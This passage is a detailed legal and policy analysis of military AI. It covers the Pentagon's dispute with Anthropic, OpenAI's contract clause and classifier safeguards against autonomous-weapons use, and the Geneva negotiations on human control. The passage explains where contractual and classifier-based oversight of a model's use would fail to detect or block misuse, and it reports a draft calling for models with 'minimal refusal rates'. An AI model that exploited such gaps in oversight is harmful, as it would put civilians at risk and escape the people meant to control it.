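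On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a category Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

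Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

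### Where the lawsuits stand

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, Judge Lin in California ruled for the company on almost all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied the statute at issue in that case.

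The Pentagon had justified the designation partly by the fear that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic can only train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before using.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the other statute, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That fear is compatible with Lin's findings about access if it concerns future models. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

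On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

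Neither lawsuit depends on how much human control a weapon needs. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. A complete victory would therefore free Anthropic from the designation but would not require the Pentagon to accept the company's limits.

### The principle, the red line and the clause

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the company's agreement with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February. He listed "human responsibility for the use of force", including for autonomous weapon systems, among OpenAI's most important safety principles, and said the Pentagon reflects these principles "in law and policy". The journalist Hayden Field, in an article carried by techyes, took this to mean that OpenAI was simply accepting existing laws and Pentagon policies, and noted that the policies can change at any time.

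The next day OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which lists three "red lines". One is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The post also reproduces part of the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The contract prohibits using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

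| Wording | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's principle | A human answers for the use of force | Always |
| OpenAI's red line | OpenAI's technology does not direct autonomous weapons | Always |
| The published clause | OpenAI's system does not "independently" direct autonomous weapons | Only where another rule "requires human control" |

These commitments differ a good deal. If an OpenAI model chose targets for a swarm of drones and a general accepted responsibility for the results, the arrangement would satisfy Altman's principle but cross the red line. Whether the Pentagon also broke the contract would depend on the clause.

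The clause prohibits a use only if the system directs a weapon, it does so independently, the weapon is autonomous, and a rule requires human control in that case.

"Direct" probably covers choosing a target for a drone or ordering it to strike. It is less clear whether it covers assigning drones to search areas or writing the target profile that a drone's own software applies. If a planner uses the model to decide where ten drones should go, the model's output strongly shapes the attack, but a lawyer could call that output advice.

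"Independently" excludes cases where a person makes the decision. If the model proposes ten targets and an officer approves them all with one click, the Pentagon could say that the officer directed the weapons. The clause sets no standard for the approval, so even approval given without thought might count.

"Autonomous weapons" presumably has the same meaning as in Directive 3000.09, so semi-autonomous weapons would fall outside the prohibition.

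### Whether any rule "requires human control"

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. The directive requires weapons to allow for human judgement rather than control, and it permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. If a court read the clause literally and looked for a rule containing the words "human control", the directive would not qualify, and the prohibition would exclude almost nothing.

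A few other rules might count as requiring human control. American policy uses the term "human control" for decisions on nuclear weapons, but an intercontinental missile is hardly an autonomous weapon in the directive's sense. The 1987 law that requires an "affirmative human decision" before certain missile defences fire fits better with the next part of OpenAI's clause, which bars the system from taking over "other high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker". The clause therefore probably bars an OpenAI model from deciding to fire those defences. The law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control.

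A court might well reject the literal reading. Judges generally avoid interpreting a contract so that one of its terms has no effect, and OpenAI could argue that "human control" was shorthand for whatever human role the directive requires. The clause would then prohibit the Pentagon from using the model in a weapon that did not allow appropriate human judgement, or that operators could not switch on and off as the directive requires. This interpretation is more sensible, but under it the clause adds little, because the directive already prohibits those uses.

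Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, similarly see a restriction followed by an exception that removes most of it, leaving the Pentagon free to use the system for any lawful purpose. They quote Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thinks the only real restriction beyond the law is the Pentagon's own policy, which it must follow but can change whenever it wants. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called the rest of the wording "window dressing", and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed.

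Bullock's exception has some value. An official who breaches an internal policy does not necessarily break the law, and outsiders usually have no standing to complain. If the policy is also a term of the contract, OpenAI can complain, but the Pentagon still determines what it can complain about.

Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that Anthropic had instead sought explicit bans that would apply whether or not the government considered a use legal. Such bans would not depend on another rule to take effect.

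### OpenAI's technical safeguards

In addition to the clause, OpenAI relies on how it supplies the model, which it says makes its approach safer than Anthropic's earlier contract. The model runs only on remote cloud servers, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI keeps full discretion over what it calls its safety stack, which includes smaller models, called classifiers, that monitor how people use the main one. Some OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government. The company argues that these measures, together with the contract and existing law, prevent its models from powering autonomous weapons.

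The restriction to the cloud does exclude an important group of weapons, those that have no radio link and that nobody can stop after launch. A drone of this kind cannot connect to a model in a data centre, so OpenAI's model cannot choose its targets during the attack.

But OpenAI overstates the point when it says that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment". A drone with a radio link can send pictures to a server and receive a target back. If nobody reviews the exchange, the drone and the server together select and engage targets without human intervention. The description that states agreed in Geneva in September 2026 covers such a combination of components "operating together", wherever the software runs. A slow or jammed connection would make this a poor design for some battles, but it would work in others.

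The classifiers could close part of this gap if they can tell how the model's answers are being used. Suppose the model receives an aerial photograph and a request to mark every armoured vehicle. The request might come from an analyst writing a report, a training exercise, or a program that passes the answer straight to a drone, and the words and picture could be identical in each case. To detect a breach, OpenAI would need to know what the Pentagon had connected to the model, as well as what the Pentagon had asked it. Some of the safeguards had also not been built when OpenAI announced them. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI would enforce its red lines partly through technical systems it "plans to build".

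OpenAI also describes its cleared staff as "in the loop", but not in the sense that they approve each strike. According to its post, the researchers help improve the systems over time. They may notice a worrying pattern of use, but nothing in the post suggests that they would see a particular strike beforehand.

### Whether the contract fixes today's policy in place

OpenAI anticipated the objection that the Pentagon could rewrite its policies. It said the contract refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to meet current standards even if the rules changed. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said on social media that the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

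The published text contains no such wording. Howard and Versweyveld point out that lawyers who want to tie a contract to the law on a given date write a *freezing clause*, mostly in international investment agreements. They note that these clauses would be unnecessary if "applicable law" already meant the law at signing. Similarly, if a shop lease allows "any lawful business" and the town later legalises cannabis sales, the tenant can normally sell cannabis unless the lease rules it out.

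Howard and Versweyveld also rely on a line of Supreme Court cases. In 1871 a railroad gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle a claim for injuries. Congress banned free passes in 1906, the railroad stopped honouring them, and in 1911 the court held that the couple could not enforce the promise. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), savings banks had taken over failing rivals after regulators promised them favourable accounting rules, which Congress then abolished. The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", and Howard and Versweyveld read the decision as holding that this included future statutes. They also cite the *sovereign acts* doctrine, under which the government is not liable to its contractors for the effects of general public measures.

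These cases show that a contract cannot stop Congress from changing the law, but OpenAI does not need it to. A supplier can license software for fewer uses than the law allows. A promise to use a model only as the 2023 directive permitted would not force anyone to break a later law, whereas the Mottleys' contract would have forced the railroad to break one. The *Winstar* decision also helps OpenAI a little, because the court held the government liable for breaking its promises to the banks. A clearly written freeze might therefore entitle OpenAI to damages, even if it could not prevent a change in policy. However, OpenAI apparently did not write one, which weakens its position.

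OpenAI's best evidence is the next sentence of the contract, which cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. A dated reference normally points to one version of a document. But this sentence is about testing, and states that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing". Howard and Versweyveld read it as a description of Pentagon policy that creates no new duty, though the word "must" makes that debatable. Even if OpenAI's reading prevailed, the sentence would fix only a duty to test weapons, and the policy on human control could still change.

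OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement within days, but only on surveillance. The wording that OpenAI published on 2 March prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and adds "for the avoidance of doubt" that this includes tracking people with personal data bought from companies. The parties were evidently able to spell out a disputed term, but they did not do so for "human control" or "independently".

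Freezing the rules would also have kept later, stricter rules out of the clause. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive in a memorandum that also requires national security AI to be "controllable". If the clause follows current policy, a weaker directive could narrow it, but the memorandum or a new act of Congress could add the requirement of human control that it now lacks. If the clause is fixed to the rules of February 2026, neither change would affect it. A stricter statute would still bind the Pentagon directly, since a use that violated it would no longer be lawful.

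### Who could enforce the clause

Outsiders normally have no claim under a contract, so it is up to OpenAI to enforce the clause. When asked what would happen if the government broke the terms, OpenAI said it could terminate the agreement but did not expect this to happen.

Threatening to end its contract would give OpenAI little leverage, because the Pentagon has other suppliers. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks, according to DW: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. Michael said then that it would have been irresponsible to rely on only one company. Ending the contract would also put OpenAI's other government business at risk, as Anthropic's experience shows.

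Anthropic's limits were strict, but the company could not see whether the Pentagon was observing them, and it could only object to breaches it knew about. Lin found that the limits were purely contractual, with no technical means for Anthropic to enforce them, and that the company could not read the Pentagon's prompts. The military version of Claude gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores either. Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

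OpenAI has a fair point when it criticises laboratories that rely mainly on usage policies. If its safeguards work as described, it can see more than Anthropic could and can block some requests itself. But it has given up the strict wording, so it may see a use that crosses its red line but is permitted by the contract.

The Washington court's ruling makes blocking such a request riskier. Katsas accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a supplier that might redesign its model to withhold functions the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized". OpenAI promises to run and update its own classifiers. If it used them to block something it considered a breach but the Pentagon considered allowed, the Pentagon could make a similar complaint. OpenAI could reply that the Pentagon had agreed to these safeguards in advance, which is a real difference from the situation the court considered.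 But if the Pentagon decides what the contract allows, the safeguards give OpenAI less power than its post implies.

Congress and the public are in a worse position than either company because they have seen only part of the contract, so they cannot check whether anyone has complied with a clause. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, complains of "minimal transparency" around military AI.

### What the disclosure lawsuit has revealed

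The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

One document, an expanded version of OpenAI's original 2025 agreement, provides for "OpenAI Mission Models" that are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates". A model that seldom refuses would remove one obstacle to misuse, although the document does not specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version with the same number.

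OpenAI says that the wording comes from an early draft, and that it rejected the phrase and kept it out of the final contract. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew this a few hours later, and eventually said that it was not final and that the correct one would follow. The Pentagon now denies that the phrase appears in any active contract with OpenAI. Drafts are sometimes misfiled, so the denials may well be true. The Pentagon could settle the matter by releasing the signed text. Whether or not the final contract contains the phrase, the Pentagon evidently wanted a model that would rarely refuse, since OpenAI attributes the draft to the department.

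The contract document of 27 February, which covers classified networks, has a section headed "System Oversight". It might explain who monitors the model and what happens when they find a problem, but the government blacked out all of it. The document also keeps the section on mission models, which the government blacked out too. A readable passage provides for OpenAI engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the regional commands that run American wars. Their stated job is to help government staff install and use the system. If they are also supposed to watch for misuse, they will be monitoring the same staff they are there to help.

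### Terms for other companies

The contracts that the four companies signed in July 2025 share much of their wording. All of them, including Anthropic's, provide for refining AI models to meet challenges in areas including "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the documents cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on the Pentagon. Her suspicion is reasonable, but "autonomous systems" also covers cargo drones and programs that defend networks, and Anthropic's usage policy still excluded lethal autonomous warfare.

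None of the released papers on Google or xAI has a section on oversight. This is not enough to conclude that those companies asked for less, because The Intercept, which has OpenAI's document for the classified networks, was still waiting in September for the equivalent documents from the others.

One of the companies that signed in May may have obtained a broader promise than OpenAI did. The Commercial Dispatch carried a report, citing an unnamed person familiar with the agreement, that it calls for human oversight of any missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. If so, the duty would not depend on another rule, and it would cover semi-autonomous missions, which OpenAI's prohibition does not. However, "oversight" is a weaker word than "control". The report does not identify the company or reproduce the text, so outsiders cannot properly compare its wording with OpenAI's.

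### The ten drones under OpenAI's clause

In the original launch, the drones run their own software and have no radio link. OpenAI's contract is relevant to the strike on the ambulance only if the commander used OpenAI's model beforehand, for example to pick the search area. Even then, the commander would have made the decision, so the model would not have directed anything independently.

The results change if the drones have a radio link and OpenAI's model plays a larger part:

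| Use of OpenAI's model | Does it direct the drones independently? | Does the clause prohibit it? |
|---|---|---|
| It suggests a search area and the commander decides | No | No |
| It proposes ten targets and an officer approves the list | Probably not | Probably not |
| It chooses each target and nobody reviews the choice | Yes | Only if a rule requires human control |
| The drones choose targets, and it can cancel strikes | Debatable | Only if it directs them and a rule requires human control |

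The officer may approve the list with very little thought. If the officer has 20 seconds to review ten targets, each gets two seconds, which is hardly enough to notice that one is an ambulance. The contract does not require the officer to take longer.

A model that chooses every target by itself plainly crosses OpenAI's red line, but the clause does not clearly prohibit this. If the drones had passed the Pentagon's senior review and the commander had thought carefully about the traffic and the time limit, the Pentagon would argue that the commander had exercised the appropriate human judgement the directive requires, and that no rule required more. OpenAI would have to persuade a court that judgement before launch is not enough, although the directive was written to allow attacks on that basis. OpenAI might do better to block the requests, if its classifiers recognised them.

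A complete ban is harder to defend when the model can only cancel strikes. A human operator with ten seconds of video per strike may have to judge two strikes at once, while a model could examine all ten strikes. If it caught nine in ten of the wrong strikes, the risk per drone would fall from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of at least one wrong strike in the launch would fall from 40% to about 5%. These numbers are invented, and a model that confuses ambulances with armoured vehicles from the air might catch far fewer. But a ban on any use of the model in autonomous weapons would prohibit this use even if it saved the ambulance. OpenAI's clause would probably allow it, though no human would control the drones after launch.

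## The draft treaty elements of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's clause takes effect only where another rule "requires human control". Diplomats in Geneva spent 2024 and 2025 drafting a text that might one day become such a rule. In the version of 18 December 2025, human judgement and control over autonomous weapons "is needed", but states only "should" take measures to ensure it, while they "must" ensure that individuals are accountable.

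### The mandate and the rolling text

In 2023 the CCW's member states told the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Elements are paragraphs that negotiators could later put into a treaty. The mandate added "without prejudging its nature", so they could also end up in a political declaration. This let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same paragraphs as those that opposed one. Russia and the United States were among those opposed, arguing that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

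The group had three years, longer than any of its earlier mandates, and was to report to the CCW's review conference at the end of 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, suggested a *rolling text* at the group's second session in 2024. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he explains that it was his "best guess" at what the elements could look like and that he planned to revise it after every formal session. The text has five parts, which delegates call boxes. Box I describes the weapons, Box II restates existing law, Box III contains prohibitions and limits, Box IV adds further measures, and Box V deals with responsibility and accountability.

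The early drafts were stricter about control. According to Digital Watch, the version of 8 November 2024 prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* describes the structure as a positive obligation combined with a prohibition. By December 2025 the prohibition was gone. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch calls for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control and regrets the loss of a line asking states to make a weapon's effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it.

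The chair also moved the phrase about judgement and control from Box II to Box III. He explained, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026), that Box II was for existing obligations and Box III for ones specific to these weapons. Australia and India had wanted the phrase out of Box II, and Australia argued that the law of armed conflict contains no such rule. The move looks like a concession to that view.

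### The compromise phrase

The March 2025 draft referred to "context-appropriate human control and judgement". In May, in den Bosch put judgement before control and circulated a background paper (CCW/GGE.1/2025/CRP.1) to help delegations discuss the concept. He told a meeting in New York that "taking the device out of a box" before use would "probably not" count as human intervention, but he did not know exactly where to draw the line.

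*Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records how several delegations understood "judgement" and "control". Britain took judgement to be forming a view about what to do, including where, when and how to use the weapon, and control to be the means of intervening and limiting the effects. Australia made much the same distinction. South Africa placed control closer to the strike, defining it as direct engagement with the weapon throughout the targeting process, and left judgement to whoever authorises the weapon's use. Under South Africa's definitions, a commander who launches ten drones without a radio link has exercised judgement but not control.

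"Context-appropriate" means that the amount and timing of control depend on the circumstances. Ireland gave the examples of the open sea, where a weapon might need less direct control, and a city, where it would need more. The qualifier also makes the phrase easier for governments to accept, since they can argue that a particular context requires very little control.

The background paper distinguished direct from indirect control. Human Rights Watch understood a "kill switch" to be direct control and parameters set before launch to be indirect, but complained that the paper was unclear on this. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany agreed that the law does not always require direct control. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript produced by speech recognition, the ICRC had pointed out in March that a weapon under direct control at all times would no longer be autonomous. It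 asked instead for control over the weapon's effects, through the kinds of bans and restrictions it wants in a treaty.

Human Rights Watch answered that the value of a kill switch depends on how much time the operator has to use it, and that limits are less useful the earlier they are set. If a civilian vehicle enters the drones' area every two minutes, a commander who sets the limits six hours before launch cannot have seen the 180 that arrive in between. It also wanted to reverse the reasoning about context. In its view, the control that people have over a weapon should determine where they may use it, because weapons built for empty places tend to spread elsewhere.

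The United States and Article 36 both objected to a passage in the paper suggesting that a weapon could itself apply distinction or proportionality, which they regard as a task for people.

### Which word each government wanted

Opening the debate on 3 March 2025, in den Bosch said he had heard "no positions that human control should not exist". The disagreement was about how to word the provision on human control.

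| Government | Preferred wording | View of the compromise phrase in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A list of specific measures, or the group's 2023 sentence on "control" | Opposed |
| Russia | "Human control", with no qualifier | Opposed |
| China | Took no side in the March debate | Unclear |
| India | "Context-appropriate human judgement" | "Not entirely opposed" |
| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Accepted |
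| Pakistan | "Human control" as the central idea | Accepted |
| Austria, Colombia, Panama and others seeking a treaty | "Meaningful human control" | Mostly accepted |

Russia held that human control already includes judgement, so the word "judgement" was unnecessary, while India held that judgement already includes control and proposed deleting "control" throughout the text. Government of India's *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025) argues that software can exercise control too, but that all control ultimately depends on human thought. The same is true of a landmine, because a person decides where to place it.

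By September India had softened its position. The Government of India's *Statement by India on Chair's Text* (2025) still points out that the group agreed on "judgement" in 2019 and "control" in 2023 without linking them. But India was willing to discuss the combined phrase if decisions made during design, programming and mission planning could satisfy it, which would mean that nobody had to do anything once the weapon was in the air.

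Russia asked for the stronger word, "control", but wanted to keep the duty weak. It listed many ways to exercise control, including limits on targets and area, timely intervention and deactivation, but insisted that each state should choose among them. It also worried that "context-appropriate" was open to different interpretations, even though it wanted every state to interpret "control" for itself.

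The United States objected to having any label. Its delegates denied that human control is a rule of humanitarian law and pointed out that governments meant different things by it. They added that nearly every delegation's armed forces already had weapons in which machines perform the critical functions. They were open to an annex listing the rules and measures that others had in mind, but asked "why we need the label" if everyone agreed on the list. Varella (2025) reports in *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice* that they also argued that using a computer on the battlefield is more ethical if it saves lives, though she thinks past claims about precise weapons give little reason to believe it will.

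According to the United Nations transcript, Norway called the American point about labels fair but wanted both a concept and a list, because the concept gives the work direction. Austria added that giving the phrase a meaning was the negotiators' job. The Americans were right that the measures matter more in practice, because an operator can follow an instruction to limit a mission to 30 minutes but not one to be context-appropriate. However, a list written in 2025 will miss some weapons built later, and a general requirement might still cover them.

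Pakistan made the most direct case for control. Its delegate argued that the judgement of a commander who cannot intervene or override the weapon has no effect, so "judgement without control is meaningless". That goes too far, because a commander's judgement not to launch does have an effect. Norway argued more carefully that people need some influence over a weapon to put their judgements into practice, and should not be "automatons pushing buttons when prompted".

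Pakistan also asked who would be responsible for an attack that no human meaningfully controlled. Australia replied that the law already deals with this, since someone who activates a weapon knowing that it will strike soldiers and civilians without distinction could be criminally liable. But it is much harder to convict a commander who knows only that each drone has a 5% chance of hitting something civilian.

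Canada was comfortable with the chair's phrase, but offered "context-appropriate human accountability and judgment" as an alternative for those who disliked the word "control". Its delegate explained that the phrase essentially meant that humans cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. Canada's alternative would have replaced control with responsibility in the only paragraph on control, and a commander who signed the order for the ten drones would have satisfied its accountability part.

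Britain's term, "involvement", is also weaker than "control", but Britain told the group that this was its way of ensuring meaningful human control, and it accepted the compromise. It agreed with the United States that humanitarian law does not expressly require human control, but maintained that nobody can comply with the law without it. It also suggested using "control" as a verb, which would at least require the drafters to say who controls what.

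In the March debate on Box II, China mainly asked for clarification of how humanitarian law applies to the new problems these weapons raise. It was more definite about which weapons the text should cover. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that China, India, Russia, the United States and others wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description.

Many of the states seeking a treaty would have preferred "meaningful" to "context-appropriate". Austria, which wanted to exclude what delegates call nominal human input, where a person takes part without affecting anything, described "context-appropriate" as a large concession. In September 2025, 42 states, including three observers, declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. In November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) noted "growing convergence" on the compromise phrase in a paper submitted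 on behalf of 42 CCW members. France, Germany and Pakistan joined the paper, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Britain did not.

### The text of 18 December 2025

Box I restored the word "identify" to the description of autonomous weapons, so a weapon now had to "identify, select, and engage a target" to qualify. Austria had warned in May that adding the word would leave only one of the five loitering munitions in the chair's background paper in the category. A clause that keeps weapons with preset target parameters in the category is meant to prevent that. Weapons used only to destroy objects also count. States could still exclude certain types of system later.

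Box II contains little that any government disputes. Humanitarian law applies to these weapons whatever technology they use, and it places duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines.

Box III begins by prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. Paragraph 2 also prohibits using autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL in the circumstances". States may not make, buy, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully, but they may keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair took this exception from the treaty banning cluster munitions. According to Acheson, one observer complained that he had left out the reporting and transparency duties that go with it.

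Under paragraph 6, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. The 2023 sentence was similar but mentioned only "control" and, as Austria pointed out, did not specify that the control had to be human.

In paragraph 7, the GGE on LAWS lists what states "should" do to ensure this judgement and control:

- **A. Chain of command:** operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
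- **B. Effects:** make sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements.
- **C. Mission parameters:** prevent the system from changing these significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
- **D. Deactivation:** make sure that the weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
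- **E. Place and target:** keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Read literally, the last measure is advice not to use these weapons against people at all, since a soldier is not an object. Few governments seem to have read it that way, and several observers still asked for an explicit ban on weapons that target people.

The list is not exhaustive, so a state could adopt other measures. Under paragraph 8, the prohibitions, requirements and measures "must be taken into account" in design, development and use. An engineer who considers a radio link for deactivation but rejects it as too heavy has arguably taken that measure into account.

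Box IV recommends that states review the legality of new weapons, test them realistically, train the people who use them, work against automation bias, and ensure context-appropriate judgement and control across the weapon's life cycle. India had wanted even softer wording, "are encouraged to". Some observers objected that legal reviews ought to be compulsory, as they already are for parties to Additional Protocol I. *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the treaty campaign Stop Killer Robots, recommends deleting the words "in addition to their legal obligations", which separate these measures from binding duties.

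Box V is worded more firmly. States, parties to a conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" for their decisions. States "must" ensure individual accountability, suppress violations, and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. They "should" provide understandable controls, instructions and training.

### "Should" for control, "must" for accountability

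Neither verb was binding in December 2025. The draft opens by stating that nothing has consensus until everything does, and its legal form was still undecided. But the choice of verb shows which duties the drafters treated as settled. In March, Robert in den Bosch had raised the choice between "should" and "must" as a way to separate legal obligations, existing or new, from recommendations. Governments had long accepted that people must be accountable for attacks, but several denied that existing law requires human control.

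Suppose one state fits radio links to all its drones but never investigates a wrong strike, while another fits no links but investigates every strike and court-martials anyone who broke the law. Under the December text, the first state fails to do something it "must" do. The second has at most ignored a recommendation, even though its drones would put an ambulance crew in more danger.

Supporters of control can use the draft to argue for a firmer duty. States must comply with humanitarian law, and under paragraph 6 compliance requires judgement and control. States must therefore have both, and "should" applies only to the particular methods in paragraph 7. This is a good argument, but it establishes only that there must be *some* context-appropriate control. A government that shares India's view could reply that its engineers and planners exercised all the control that the context required.

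Paragraph 2 is firmer because it is a prohibition. It covers part of what control means, the ability to foresee and limit what a weapon does, without using the word. It uses "limited", while the recommendation in paragraph 7 refers to effects that people can anticipate and "control". The drafters may not have intended any difference, but a commander can limit a weapon's effects before launch without being able to change them afterwards. The prohibition is therefore easier to satisfy than the recommendation.

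The accountability duty is also fairly narrow, despite the word "must". States must ensure individual accountability "in accordance with their obligations under IHL", and those obligations do not require them to punish every honest mistake. This duty is therefore much narrower than the one expressed with the weaker verb.

States "should" have a chain of command as a means of control under Box III, but "must" have one as a means of accountability under Box V. The requirement in Box V probably prevails, because a government can hardly treat the same chain as both optional and compulsory. As under the 2019 principles, however, the chain of command need not include anyone who can recall a drone.

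### The ten drones under Boxes III and V

The launch does surprisingly well under paragraph 7:

| Measure in Box III, paragraph 7 | The launch of ten drones |
|---|---|
| A. Responsible chain of command, with a human legal assessment | Met, if the commander had authority and considered the civilian traffic |
| B. Effects that people can adequately anticipate and control | All four suggested limits are in place; whether they are adequate is debatable |
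| C. No significant change of mission parameters by the system | Met, if the drones' target profile stays fixed |
| D. Deactivation and/or a self-deactivation mechanism | Met, if a timer disables the drones after 30 minutes |
| E. Defined perimeter and military objects only | Met on paper, since the order covers only armoured vehicles in a fixed area |

The draft does not quantify "adequately", and even with the four limits there was still a 40% chance of at least one wrong strike. With four drones instead of ten, the chance would fall to about 19%, since 1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.19. If the commander then sent another four and another two, the total risk would return to 40%. But between launches someone could look at the area again and notice ambulances heading to the first wrecks. Limiting the number of engagements therefore helps most if a person reassesses the attack before each new launch.

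The measure on mission parameters would matter more if the drones could adapt. For example, the software might attack anything that matches its stored profile by at least 90%, but lower that threshold to 80% when it finds few targets. The drones would then hit more armoured vehicles and probably more lorries and ambulances. The draft does not specify whether lowering the threshold is a "significant" change. Observers had doubts about that word when the chair presented the text in January 2026.

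The measure on deactivation comes closest to requiring that a person be able to stop the attack, but "and/or" makes that optional. If the ambulance arrives after 12 minutes, a timer set for 30 minutes would not protect it. With "and" in place of "and/or", the measure would have required both a way to deactivate the drones in time and a mechanism on board, and the launch would probably not have met that requirement.

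The draft does not settle whether the law requires someone to verify each object, as the Lieber Institute argues, or whether a sound estimate for the whole area is enough. Paragraph 2 prohibited the launch in the first case but may have allowed it in the second.

Box V has more definite consequences after the ambulance has been hit. The commander and the state remain responsible, and the state must have an effective way to investigate, because a strike on an ambulance may well have violated the law. If investigators find that the army never told the commander that the drones mistakenly attack 1% of the civilian vehicles they meet, the army has neglected its training, which Box V recommends with the word "should" but does not require.

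The state must investigate the strike, but the investigators may also have little evidence. The drone exploded, it had no link for sending pictures back, and nobody watched it choose its target. Since the chair removed the line about "traceable and explainable" effects, neither Box III nor Box V calls for weapons that record why they attacked something, so the state need not have kept the evidence that would explain the strike.

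## What states deleted and decided in Geneva in 2026

The experts' group had until 4 September 2026 to turn the December draft into a report that no CCW member would block. It did so only after deleting several provisions that would have specified for armed forces what control over a weapon involves. In November the CCW's review conference had to decide what to do with the report, and it also reached agreement by deleting text, in this case words that Russia would not accept.

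### The July draft

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft of the final report on 7 July, according to UNODA. The five boxes had become 22 numbered paragraphs. The ICRC described the main ones in its August working paper. Paragraph 36 required human judgement and control and listed four measures to put them into practice. Paragraph 32 kept the prohibition on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Paragraphs 38 and 39 covered a weapon's whole life, including testing in realistic and varied conditions.

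Paragraph 39(c) was stronger than the December text in one respect. It restored the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which had appeared in earlier wording but were gone by December. The ICRC considered these requirements essential to meaningful human control because a commander can foresee what a weapon will do only if it behaves in battle much as it did in testing.

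The July draft was weaker in another respect because it no longer included the measure that restricted autonomous weapons to military objects, which the ICRC had understood to mean objects that are military by nature.

### The Red Cross proposal on weapons that target people

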